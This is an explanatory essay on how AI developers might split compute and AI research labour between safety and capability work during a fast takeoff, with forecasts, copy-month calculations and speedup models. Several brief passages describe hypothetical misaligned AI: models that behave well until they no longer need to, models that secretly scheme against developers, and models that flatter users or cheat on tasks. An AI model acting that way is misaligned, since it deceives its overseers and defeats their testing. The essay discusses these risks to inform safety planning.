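# Dividing AI research labour between safety and capabilities in the last stage before highly capable AI

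## What crunch time is and what has to be divided

Once AI models can do most of the work of AI research, developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind will have to decide how much of their computing power to devote to making their models stronger and how much to making them safe. Capability research makes the next models stronger, and includes experiments and the training of the models themselves. Safety research makes models less likely to cause harm. Much of it concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend, be honest about what it is doing and stay open to correction. It also includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and testing for dangerous abilities or behaviour.

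When humans do the research, dividing it between safety and capabilities is mostly a matter of how many researchers a company hires for each. Both groups use the company's compute, meaning the chips in its data centres and the processing they can do. Once AI can do research, the company can add labour without hiring anyone. A trained model is a file, and the developer can run as many copies of it at once as it has chips for. If one copy can write code, set up an experiment and interpret the result, a thousand copies amount to a research department. AI labour means the research that these copies do, and the supply of chips limits how much of it there can be.

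Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the work of building a frontier model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research. AI systems already do part of this work. If they did nearly all of it, progress could speed up greatly, because there would be far more labour and because that labour would keep improving as AI researchers built models that were better researchers than themselves.

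The speed of such a loop is uncertain. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a quantitative forecast from a group that studies AI timelines, tracks automated coding, which lets a project carry out experiments faster, and "research taste", the skill of setting directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. The loop can speed up through research taste alone, without extra chips, only if AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In some of the group's simulations, AI goes from matching the best human AI researchers to far surpassing humans at almost everything within months, but in others the loop stalls until more compute arrives. The group notes that only some of the model's numbers are based on data and the rest are guesses.

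### The window

Crunch time is the period when AI can greatly speed up research but is not yet beyond human control. Ajeya Cotra, who led technical AI safety grantmaking at the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2024 and now works at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, described it in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. In Cotra's account, it begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated research and development at the leading company, and ends when AI becomes "uncontrollably powerful". The systems may not be very dangerous at first, but the company could pass very quickly from useful, manageable AI to AI it cannot control, because progress that would otherwise have taken ten or twenty years might take one or two years, or even six months.

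Cotra expects crunch time to last about 12 months by default. *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (2026), the 80,000 Hours summary of the conversation, gives "perhaps a year or less". This is one informed person's guess about something that has never happened, and Cotra at one point allows for two years or even six. Cotra's proposal to redirect AI labour towards protective work during crunch time requires the window to last at least six months or a year without any drastic slowdown, and people to notice it approaching. If AI went from ordinary to vastly superhuman in days or weeks, there would be no time to divide its labour.

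A long crunch time could also be useless for safety work. Cotra describes an unlucky order of events in which AI becomes extremely good at AI research and at nothing else, not even at closely similar safety research. A company might then know for six months that it was in crunch time and have no AI labour fit for safety work. Cotra's partial answer is that the company could have these AIs work on developing the missing skills. That seems right, though it would use up some of the six months.

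Cotra's default of 12 months assumes that nearly all AI labour goes into making more and better AI. A complete pause would reduce that fraction to zero, and Cotra stresses that there is a whole range between the two. Given a clear warning, Cotra would prefer the transition to take at least ten times as long. The length of crunch time therefore depends partly on the technology and partly on how developers use their compute during it.

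### Two milestones

The period when AI is "not yet beyond human control" is hard to date, so forecasters use capability milestones instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026, relies on two.

The Automated Coder is the milestone at which AI fully automates software engineering for AI research. The group's practical test is whether companies would rather fire all their human software engineers than give up using AI. The later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The takeoff period is the time between the two milestones. The proposals use 1.5 years as an example of its length when development runs at full speed. The group members' median estimates for when the Automated Coder will arrive range from 2027 to 2030, and each member is quite unsure. In the 2025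 interview, Cotra thought top-expert-dominating AI would probably arrive in the early 2030s.

An Automated Coder can build any experiment it is asked to, but people may still be better at deciding which experiments are worth building. The *AI Futures Model* therefore includes an intermediate milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, at which human researchers in the field become obsolete. Cotra's threshold, from a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, also covers more than coding. By that definition, AI research is fully automated when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress on the relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25 percent. People who use different definitions can disagree about whether AI has automated research at a company even when they agree on all the facts about it.

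Crunch time and the takeoff period overlap heavily. Takeoff starts and ends when AI reaches particular levels of ability, whereas crunch time ends with the loss of control, which could happen before AI dominates top experts, well after, or never.

### Three uses for the same chips

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) divides a developer's compute into three uses: running models for paying customers, capability research and safety research. The AI Futures Project uses the same three categories in its proposals, and counts two kinds of work as safety. The first is research done ahead of time to solve a problem, and the second is protection while models run, such as using AI to monitor other AI, which can also take a lot of compute.

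Gan assigns each unit of compute to exactly one use. For a developer with 100 units, Split A below is Gan's assumed starting allocation, and Split B moves ten units from capability research to safety research.

| | Split A | Split B |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 45 | 45 |
| Capability research | 50 | 40 |
| Safety research | 5 | 15 |
| Safety share of all compute | 5% | 15% |
| Safety share of research compute | 9% | 27% |

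The ten units had to come from some other use, and taking them from customers instead would leave 35 units for customers and 50 for capability research. The bottom two rows also show why a "safety share" means little unless one knows what it is a share of. The same five units are 5 percent of everything the developer owns or rents and 9 percent of what it uses for research.

A company's total compute is largely settled over a takeoff period of a year or so, though a rich company could buy another ten units over several years. The filing that Anthropic made before selling shares to the public in 2026, which Gan quotes, gives some evidence of this. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, well before it uses the chips. It also reports that demand for compute has historically exceeded the available capacity, so there is no idle reserve. Anthropic describes its compute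 as "a single, fungible pool" that it directs among its various uses. The pool is probably a little less fungible than that, since Anthropic warns in the same filing that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. For example, chips set up for training may not be good for serving customers.

Growth in compute does not remove the trade-off either. In Gan's scenario, installed compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5 percent share gives safety twice as much compute after each doubling. The capability budget doubles too, and each unit of compute can still be used for only one of the two.

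The uses overlap more than the table shows. A nonprofit that pays a developer for access to its models and uses them for alignment work counts as a customer in these accounts, though the work is safety research. Serving customers also brings in revenue that helps pay for later chips. And much research mixes safety and capabilities, which the AI Futures Project expects will make a split seriously difficult to enforce.

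### Researchers, experiments and training runs

Some research compute runs the AI researchers, some runs the experiments they design, and some trains new models.

Training the model that a company eventually releases takes a smaller share of research compute spending than people tend to assume. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated this share for three companies. At OpenAI in 2024, final training runs took 9.6 percent of roughly $5 billion. At the Chinese developers Z.ai and MiniMax, over slightly later periods, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 percent. The rest went on things like experiments at various scales, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI, the research group behind these estimates, notes that some of the experiments are "derisking runs", which prepare for a final run. The estimates measure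 money, and experiments tend to keep chips less busy than a final run does, so experiments probably make up a somewhat smaller share of the actual calculations. The estimates also date from 2024 and 2025, and Denain and Wu do not list running AIs as researchers among the uses of compute. In crunch time, it could be one of the largest.

Adding AI researchers does not speed up progress proportionally, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. In the *AI Futures Model*, once labour is plentiful, the limited supply of compute for experiments becomes the bottleneck, and further improvements in automated coding matter less and less. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a 2026 post about one of Anthropic's models, Redwood Research guesses that researchers working about five times as fast would roughly double the overall pace of AI progress. Anthropic's own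 estimate implied that doubling the pace would take a far larger boost, which Redwood Research reads as roughly fortyfold. A company can ease the bottleneck by favouring research that needs much thought and few chips, or by getting better at choosing which experiments to run.

A share of AI labour is therefore different from a share of compute. Suppose that in Split A, 20 of the 55 research units run AI researchers and 35 go to experiments and training. If safety's five units all run researchers, safety has a quarter of the AI labour, 9 percent of the research compute and none of the experiments. Whether that is generous depends on how much safety work is reading, reasoning and writing code, and how much requires tests on large models.

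### Why the split matters

Shifting compute toward either capability or safety research changes both the danger and the time left to deal with it. More compute for capability research brings stronger models sooner. These models can do more harm if their goals are wrong, and their earlier arrival leaves less time to find that out, but they are also better researchers, and a developer can put them to work on safety. More compute for safety research lowers the danger directly, and what is learned early also protects against later models. If that compute comes out of capability research, stronger models also arrive later, which gives safety work longer to accumulate before each new level of ability. However, Gan points out that a slower developer spends more months at each level, which gives a dangerous model in daily use more occasions to do something its developers did not intend. Taking the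 compute from customers instead avoids this because the stronger models arrive on schedule, but the customers lose services and the developer loses revenue.

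## How takeoff speed changes the researcher-hours available

A developer's safety share determines what fraction of its AI researchers work on safety. How much safety work they finish before top-expert-dominating AI arrives also depends on how many AI researchers there are and how many months they have. In the example below, a three-year takeoff yields more than thirty times as much safety work as a nine-month takeoff with the same safety share.

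### Counting the hours

The count starts with the compute that a developer assigns to running AI researchers. Dividing this by the compute that one copy needs gives the number of copies. A copy may think faster than a human, and an hour of its thinking may be worth more or less than a human's, so the count needs a factor for speed and another for quality. Multiplying by the safety share gives the safety labour at one moment, and adding this up over the takeoff period gives the total:

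H = h × ∫₀ᵀ s(t) × [C(t) / c(t)] × v(t) × q(t) dt

- H is the total safety research done by AI, in researcher-hours.
- T is the length of the takeoff period in months, and t is the number of months since it began.
- C(t) is the compute that runs AI researchers.
- c(t) is the compute that one copy needs, so C(t) / c(t) is the number of copies.
- v(t) is a copy's thinking speed, where 1 is human speed.
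- q(t) is the quality of its work, where 1 is the quality of a skilled human researcher.
- s(t) is the safety share, here a fraction of the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out experiments and training.
- h is the number of hours a copy works in a month, about 730 if it never stops.

The quality factor is the weakest part of the calculation. Multiplying by it implies that enough mediocre researchers can replace an excellent one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) objects to this assumption in standard growth models, because it would mean that some number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. If AI cannot do a task at all, q is zero for that task and more copies do not help. The total is therefore best read as an amount of labour, some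 of which may be useless for the hardest problems.

### Takeoffs of nine months, eighteen months and three years

Suppose a developer can run 100,000 AI researchers on the day it completes an Automated Coder. The number is illustrative but not outlandish. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* argues that soon after AI can automate AI research, it will be possible to run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

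Safety gets a constant 5 percent of the copies, so 5,000 at the start. Compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, and for now each copy's speed, quality and compute needs stay the same. After t months safety has 5,000 × 2^(t/6) copies. Over the whole takeoff this adds up to

5,000 × (6 / ln 2) × (2^(T/6) − 1) copy-months,

where a copy-month is one copy working for one month. A nine-month takeoff gives about 79,000 copy-months, an 18-month takeoff 303,000 and a 36-month takeoff 2.7 million. If every copy matched a skilled human in speed and quality and never stopped working, these would be about 58 million, 221 million and 2 billion researcher-hours. A human researcher works perhaps 2,000 hours a year, so even the nine-month takeoff would supply some 29,000 human years of safety research.

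Doubling the length of the takeoff much more than doubles the labour. Going from nine months to 18 multiplies the total by almost four, and going from 18 to 36 multiplies it by nine. If compute did not grow, the totals would be 45,000, 90,000 and 180,000 copy-months, so most of the labour in the longest takeoff comes from chips that the developer did not have at the start. Most of the labour also comes late. In the 18-month takeoff, 57 percent of it comes in the last six months, when the models that need aligning are already close to top-expert level. Whether a developer should wait for this late labour or use more at the start is a separate question.

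Most of the chips that arrive during a nine-month takeoff will be ones ordered before it began. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a very large data centre takes one to three years to build.

The researcher-hours available also depend on how many copies the developer can run at the start. At the same rate of growth, a developer that reaches the Automated Coder two years later starts with 16 times the compute, and could run 1.6 million copies on the first day instead of 100,000.

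### When software makes copies cheaper

Better software can reduce the compute each copy needs, so the same chips can run more AI researchers. The table adds this effect to the example in two ways.

| Copy-months of safety research | 9-month takeoff | 18-month takeoff | 36-month takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute doubles every six months, no software progress | 79,000 | 303,000 | 2.7 million |
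| The same, and compute per copy halves every six months | 151,000 | 1.4 million | 89 million |
| The same compute growth, and compute per copy falls eightfold over the takeoff, however long it lasts | 312,000 | 1.4 million | 14.7 million |

If the compute needed per copy halves every six months, the number of copies doubles every three months. A long takeoff therefore provides far more researcher-hours than a short one, and in the 18-month case 76 percent of them now come in the last six months.

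But that comparison is a bit unfair to fast takeoffs. Takeoff ends when AI reaches a certain level of ability, and it might end quickly because software is improving quickly. In the bottom row, every takeoff therefore has the same total software gain, and only the time it takes varies. The nine-month takeoff now supplies slightly more safety labour than an 18-month takeoff with no software progress, so a fast takeoff need not be short of labour. Slower is still better, since an 18-month takeoff with the same total software gain supplies more than four times as much safety labour as the nine-month one.

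The developer may also use its software gains to get better AI researchers instead of more of them. If it runs larger models that think longer about each problem, compute per copy could rise.

### Can the growth sustain itself?

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, models whether software progress could keep accelerating with no new chips or human researchers, a scenario economists and forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. "Compute" in the model means only inference compute, which runs trained models as automated researchers, and excludes compute used to train new models or run experiments.

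AI research in the model consists of many tasks, and AI can do some of them. Tadepalli defines capability, written α, as the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, ν, as the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. Both rise with the level of AI technology, A. Multiplying efficiency by the fixed stock of chips, Z, gives what Tadepalli calls effective compute:

X = ν(A) × Z

X counts AI labour in researcher-equivalents, so it does the same job as copies times speed times quality in the formula for H. The difference is that the model also keeps track of the tasks that AI cannot do. Research needs all the tasks, and human researchers must do whatever AI cannot, which puts a ceiling on total research output however many copies are running:

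ceiling = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the number of human researchers and σ measures how easily more work on one task makes up for less on another. With Tadepalli's estimate of 0.61 for σ, automating half the tasks allows at most about six times the output of the human staff alone. Automating 90 percent raises that ceiling to about 370 times. Greater capability raises the ceiling by automating more tasks, but the same chips are then spread over those tasks, so only greater efficiency, which doesn't change the ceiling, adds AI researchers.

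An explosion therefore needs both to improve fast enough. Progress in the model follows

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^(1 − β),

where R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ, at most 1, allows for duplicated work when many researchers work at once, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If efficiency rises by η percent, and the share of tasks left to humans shrinks by μ percent, for each 1 percent rise in A, the two rates of return are

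efficiency returns = λη / β, and capability returns = λμ / [(1 − σ)β].

Each of these is the number of times efficiency, or the ceiling, doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Growth accelerates only if both exceed 1. Below 1, each round of progress needs more research effort than the previous round made possible.

Tadepalli estimates capability returns from the length of tasks that AI can complete, which METR measures in human working time, and takes estimates of efficiency progress from earlier research. The estimated capability returns are 3.45 (95 percent interval 0.60 to 8.22), and the estimated efficiency returns are 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations that vary all the inputs.

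The 49 percent is not very informative by itself, since one would guess about the same without a model. The model is more useful for identifying where the uncertainty comes from. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Knowing this rate would resolve 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing everything else would resolve 24 percent. Explosions occur in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

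Because the model leaves out experiments, a shortage of chips for testing ideas could still stop an explosion that is possible in the model. The model also doesn't estimate how many months a takeoff would last. Efficiency most often decides whether growth accelerates, and it also lets AI researchers run on less compute. This suggests that a takeoff that is fast because of efficiency should leave the developer with plenty of copies to work on safety, as in the bottom row of the table, but little time.

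### Parallel hours and serial time

Some research can be divided among many copies of an AI. A thousand copies can read a thousand transcripts of a model's behaviour in the time that one copy needs for one. Other research takes serial time, which is the calendar time needed for steps that must happen in order, and more copies cannot shorten it. Suppose that testing an alignment method requires a two-month training run, and that researchers need the results of each run to design the next. Four runs fit into nine months, nine runs into 18 months and 18 runs into three years, whether safety research has 5,000 copies or 5 million.

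Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that standard growth models allow for some duplicated effort but still assume that research can go arbitrarily fast with enough researchers. Trammell's counterexample is a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements, probably several times over.

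Trammell describes two such limits in AI research. Experiments contain computations that must wait for earlier ones, so more chips allow more experiments to run at once but do not make any single experiment finish sooner. Researchers also have to avoid repeating each other's work and learn from each other's results, which gets harder with a million of them. AI copies should be easier to coordinate than people in some ways, since they can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. But current copies of a model tend to share the same biases, so many of them may miss the same thing. At any given moment, adding researchers beyond some number is useless. Trammell notes that hardly anyone has studied that number, and suggests estimating it by giving the same research problem to larger and larger groups of AI agents.

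Even mild duplication changes the comparison between takeoffs. In the table, a nine-month takeoff with software progress and an 18-month takeoff without it each provide about 300,000 copy-months. Suppose λ is 0.5 for safety research, so four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. If we ignore the growing difficulty of finding ideas, the 18-month takeoff yields about 46 percent more safety progress than the nine-month one, from slightly less labour.

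Thinking speed can make up for some of the missing time. A thousand copies thinking at 100 times human speed supply the same number of researcher-hours, H, as 100,000 copies at human speed, but they can finish a long chain of reasoning much sooner. At 100 times human speed, one copy could do 75 years of continuous thinking in nine months, though faster thinking would not shorten the two-month training run.

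### Soares's argument

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI alignment nonprofit, argued in 2022 that serial work is the bottleneck in alignment. He was replying to researchers who defended work that advances AI capabilities on the grounds that it advances alignment more.

Soares gives a toy example in which aligning a highly capable AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into pieces of five years each, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The remaining 100 consist of four pieces that different people can work on at the same time, but each takes 25 years from start to finish. If highly capable AI is 26 years away, research that brings it two years closer leaves too little time to finish the four long pieces, even if the same research completes the other 900 person-years of work.

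The serial work Soares has in mind is mostly theoretical, such as finding the right concepts for thinking about minds and goals. He compares it to general relativity, which arguably required one person to think for years, and suspects that a field sometimes has to wait for a new generation of researchers to see past a flawed framework. Studying how existing models behave is easier to divide among researchers working in parallel. Soares expected a handful of years at best between the first rudimentary general AI and the point where alignment has to work.

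If this is right, the copy-months in the table mostly measure labour for the part of alignment that would get done anyway. A larger safety share would add more of that labour, but only a slower takeoff would provide what the rest of alignment needs.

How much this should worry a developer depends on what alignment turns out to require. Engineering is usually easier to divide up than mathematics, and wartime projects have made rapid progress by adding people. Soares's side can answer that adding people works once they know what they are trying to build, and that alignment has not reached that stage. Developers might manage without a full theory if their methods are good enough to align the next model, which could then help align the one after. This requires alignment methods to stay ahead of capabilities at every step, which is much easier in a slow takeoff.

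Researchers also cannot easily tell in advance which work is serial, and some serial work cannot start until there is something to study. Interpretability researchers learned little from the internal features of very small image-recognition networks but could make sense of many of those in larger ones. If that pattern holds, some safety research will have to wait for more capable models. Capability research also has serial steps, and where these slow it down, the takeoff lasts longer and safety researchers have more weeks to work.

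The most important objection for crunch time is that Soares's 25 years are human years. An AI that thinks 100 times as fast would do 25 years of pure thought in three months, and a new copy would not need two decades to grow up before it could question the old framework. This weakens the case for applying the toy example to AI labour. But these advantages help only with steps that consist of thinking, and the objection holds only if AI is good at the conceptual work Soares considers hardest.

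Daniel Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, takes a position somewhere in between. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published for 80,000 Hours, he doubts that even a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. He thinks a billion aligned AIs thinking at 100 times human speed might plausibly do it in a few years, but probably not in a few months, and he expects they would need more than a year.

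One of Kokotajlo's reasons is that researchers cannot simply test for the worst failures. A misaligned model that understands its situation might behave well until it no longer needs to, so the usual cycle of noticing and fixing problems may not work. Delays also add up, because developers may change how they build AI several times on the way to superintelligence, with several training runs each time. Kokotajlo expects that they will sometimes have to stop and restart a run. Safety measures can take time too, for example by making a training run longer.

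A fast takeoff can therefore supply many researcher-hours but too little calendar time. The nine-month takeoff in the bottom row of the table provides 312,000 copy-months, or about 114,000 human years of research if the copies work at human speed and quality. If researchers find a serious flaw four times and need two months to retrain the model each time, retraining takes eight of the nine months. More copies could help them choose a better fix each time, but would not give them time for a fifth retraining. Kokotajlo's few years also depend on the AI researchers already being aligned, which is part of what the developer is trying to establish.

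### How long takeoff might last

Eli Lifland, another of the AI Futures Project's forecasters, gives a median of about 1.25 years for the takeoff period in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. In the example with compute growth alone, this would give safety about 202,000 copy-months. For the longer period from the Automated Coder to superintelligence (AI that is much better than the best humans at almost everything), Lifland's median is two years and the 80th percentile is ten years or a bit more.

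Subtracting one median date from another can misstate the length of takeoff. In the interview, Lifland's median dates for the Automated Coder and top-expert-dominating AI are 2032 and 2035, three years apart, but the median gap is only 1.25 years because both the arrival of the Automated Coder and the takeoff after it might take very long. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) has since moved Lifland's median for the Automated Coder from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about 1.5 years earlier, so the main change was that takeoff starts sooner.

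The long tail also makes the average number of hours a poor basis for planning. If takeoffs of nine, 18 and 36 months were equally likely, the average in the compute-only example would be about a million copy-months, and 88 percent of that would come from the 36-month case. A developer that planned around the average would be relying on labour it would have only if takeoff were slow.

These forecasts depend most on how quickly AI's research taste improves. In the December 2025 version of its model, the AI Futures Project examined what would happen after full automation if only taste improved, with no extra compute or better coding. Under Lifland's median estimates, each doubling of AI's speedup of research takes 20 percent longer than the one before, so better taste alone does not produce an explosion. In 38 percent of simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the one before.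 The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, assumed that each doubling took about 30 percent less time than the last.

The model's simulations give a 26 percent chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year and a 43 percent chance in under three. Lifland then raises these by judgement to 30 and 60 percent. One reason is that AI could also automate chip design, chip production and much of the economy, which the model leaves out. Another is that developers with vast amounts of AI labour could turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

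In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed the model to simulate the training run that puts software improvements into a new AI. This made very fast takeoffs less likely, because a better training method doesn't improve a developer's AI researchers until the developer has trained a new AI with it. Lifland also raised an estimate of how quickly research taste improves, which on its own makes very fast takeoffs more likely.

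Brendan Halstead, a third forecaster in the group, further adjusted for things the model might omit, using guessed limits on the length of takeoff. Halstead capped takeoff at two, five or ten years in many simulations, because automating hardware would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely. Halstead also set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations, in case AI research contains serial bottlenecks that nobody has thought to model.

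The August forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so takeoff would last longer than they imply if a developer or a government deliberately slowed it.

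## Why AI may speed up safety and capability research by different amounts

An hour of AI labour may advance one kind of research more than the other. If AI labour makes capability research eight times as fast and safety research only twice as fast, safety research falls behind even at a developer that divides its AI labour equally between the two.

A field's speedup is how many times faster it advances with AI labour than without it. Jan Wehner explains in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* that a field with a speedup of 10 makes ten years of progress in one. The speedup ratio is the speedup of safety research divided by the speedup of capability research. For the developer above, the ratio is 2/8, or 0.25.

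Progress from extra chips does not count towards a speedup, because the field would have had those chips anyway. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimates that compute grows threefold a year and that this alone multiplies the inputs to AI research by about 1.6 each year. If a developer's capability research depended entirely on chips, its capability speedup would be 1, but its models could still improve quickly. Safety research could therefore fall behind even if AI speeds it up much more than capability research.

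### Faster tasks, faster researchers, faster progress

People often quote other numbers as if they were speedups, such as the time AI saves on particular tasks. This tends to exaggerate the speedup, because people take on extra tasks once AI makes them easy. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, which nobody would have bothered to draw by hand. AI might make such work 20 times faster without adding much to the research.

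Another measure of AI's contribution is the share of the work it does. Redwood Research points out that having AI do 90 percent of the work can be far less useful than having every employee work ten times as fast. The humans may spend much of their time learning enough about a problem to tell the AI what to do, and it is unclear whether to count that as their work or the AI's.

The numbers shrink quickly on the way from tasks to progress. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each produced eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, which the company calls "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. A standard economic model then implies that each researcher's output rose by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. To get from researchers to research,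 Redwood Research uses a rough formula:

research progress ∝ (researcher speed)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

If researchers work 2.8 times as fast but have the same compute for experiments, research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Redwood Research also attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, which faster researchers do not speed up. Including that third lowers the speedup of capability research to about 1.5 times. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the modelling, but under any similar assumptions, producing eight times as much code speeds up progress by much less than eight times.

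### The work that AI cannot do

The computer scientist Gene Amdahl gave his name to a formula for how much a computation gains when only part of it gets faster. It applies equally well to research:

speedup = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/k]

Here p is the share of the original working time spent on tasks AI can speed up, and k is how many times faster those tasks become. Suppose AI makes 90 percent of the work 100 times faster (p = 0.9, k = 100) and leaves 10 percent to humans. The speedup is 1 / (0.1 + 0.009), or about 9. The work left to humans now takes up 92 percent of the time, so even infinitely fast AI would only raise the speedup to 10.

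This assumes that each step forward needs the same mix of tasks as before. In practice, researchers can often do more of what has become cheap and less of what has not, for example by running many mediocre experiments instead of thinking hard about which one to run. Kwa uses a more general formula that allows for this:

speedup = [p × k^(σ − 1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ − 1))

As in Tadepalli's model, σ measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. When σ is 0, the formula reduces to Amdahl's, and making 90 percent of the work 100 times faster gives a speedup of about 9. With Tadepalli's estimate of 0.61, the speedup is about 35, and as σ approaches 1, it approaches 63. These differences depend entirely on how easily the sped-up work can replace the 10 percent left to humans, and there is no reason to expect that to be the same in safety and capability research. Thousands of extra tests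 may well make up for a poor choice of experiment, but probably not for a missing argument about why a model that passes them is safe.

Amdahl's formula also stops being a limit once AI can do every task. Any limit then has to come from something else, such as the time and chips that experiments need. Steve Newman had used the formula to criticise the very large speedups in the scenario *AI 2027*. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepts having partly misread the scenario's definition of a superhuman AI researcher, which must be able to do the whole job of the best human one. Newman still finds the highest speedups hard to believe.

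### What human groundwork is worth

Until then, humans and AI do the research together, and the value of the human work depends on how the two contributions combine. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (2025) describes two possibilities. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter whether humans or AI do it. In the multiplicative model, humans are somewhat like supervisors of AI graduate students, whose achievements depend on how well the supervisors can direct and judge them. If H is the human contribution and A the AI contribution, progress is H + A in the first model and H × A in the second.

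Suppose A is 1,000 and humans could double H from 10 to 20 by working harder before crunch time. This would raise the total by about 1 percent in the additive model, from 1,010 to 1,020, but double it in the multiplicative model.

If the additive model is right, human alignment research today contributes little, and people should work on safely getting useful research out of later AIs, or campaign for a pause that gives those AIs more time. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that if the multiplicative model is right, each unit of understanding that humans build now might be worth ten in the last stage before highly capable AI. In that case, it also becomes more important to start on ambitious ideas that the next generation of AI will not make obsolete.

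One commenter thought that a shortage of good supervisors would not last long, and that a worse problem would be having powerful models that developers dare not use. They therefore thought the best preparation was better oversight, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, which would help with every research problem at once. Someone objected that this means using stronger models at the same chance of catastrophe, and that nobody has a scientific way to estimate that chance. The commenter then suggested instead comparing plans by how worried the safety team is about each. That seems workable, although it relies on the team's understanding, which is scarce according to the multiplicative model.

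Both models are probably right about some research. When a test can show whether an AI's result is good, the AI needs little supervision and its work roughly adds to everyone else's. But if only an expert can judge the result, the expert's understanding limits how much AI labour is useful. Another reader of the post reported that language models helped only with questions the reader could almost answer already, because otherwise the reader couldn't spot wrong answers. The need for expert judgement is a bigger handicap for alignment, a young field with few experts, than for capability research.

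### Labour and compute

The main reason to expect a speedup ratio above 1 is that AI adds labour, and safety research may be limited more by labour, while capability research may be limited more by compute.

The exponents in Redwood Research's formula are guesses. With a labour exponent of 0.55, making researchers four times as fast makes research about 2.15 times as fast. Redwood Research also considers exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and these would make research 1.5 and 2.6 times as fast, respectively. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast. They thought compute for experiments would probably hold progress back even with 900 times the labour.

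The statistical evidence is less clear. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), estimated σ between labour and research compute. In their baseline model the two are strong substitutes, so plentiful labour could make up for scarce chips. In a second model, which accounts for experiments that must grow with the largest AI models, σ is about 0, so experiments limit progress as the human tenth does in Amdahl's formula. They had little data, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), a review of the research, still describes the evidence on compute bottlenecks as mixed.

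How much AI speeds up capability research depends heavily on how well small experiments predict what happens in large models. If compute is a hard limit, past some point researchers learn only a tenth as much from an experiment at a tenth of the scale. One participant in the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* accepted this implication, while another found it a bit implausible. If small experiments are more informative than that, AI researchers can keep making progress on capabilities by running lots of them.

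Safety research seems to need less compute than capabilities research. Some of it is theory, which needs almost no compute beyond what it takes to run the AI researchers themselves. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that alignment experiments also often need much less compute than capabilities experiments. For instance, researchers can look for a hidden objective in a trained model without training a new frontier model.

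But some safety research may need large, expensive experiments. Carlsmith imagines that ordinary pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, turns out to produce models that secretly scheme against their developers. Finding a version that avoids this could take many expensive runs. Anthropic has long argued that it needs frontier models to do safety research on, which suggests that small models are not enough for some of the most important questions. Cheap experiments can also leave open questions that are expensive to answer. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) used AI agents to develop alignment methods but did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

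A developer can also create a compute bottleneck in safety research by giving it many AI researchers but very few chips for experiments. Safety research's advantage from being limited by labour rather than compute therefore shrinks as developers add AI researchers, unless they also add compute for safety experiments.

### What researchers can check

Capability researchers usually find it easier to tell whether their work has succeeded. Carlsmith sorts research into three kinds by how people evaluate it.

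"Number-go-up" research has a clear measurement to improve, such as how accurately a model predicts text. Much capability research is of this kind, and so is some alignment research, including work to reduce how often a model flatters users or cheats on its tasks.

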